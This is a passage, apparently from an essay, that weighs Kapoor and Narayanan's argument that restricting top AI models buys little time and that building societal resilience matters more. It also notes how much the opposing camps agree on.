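In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting the best models gains a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. They conclude that governments should strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets. They point to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done little to build resilience so far, which weakens the case for relying on it. A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used the time.

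In practice the two sides agree on a good deal, including transparency rules and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as about 75% allies. They are also closer on timing than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On that view too, the effects would fall within the 30 years covered by the office worker's pension form.
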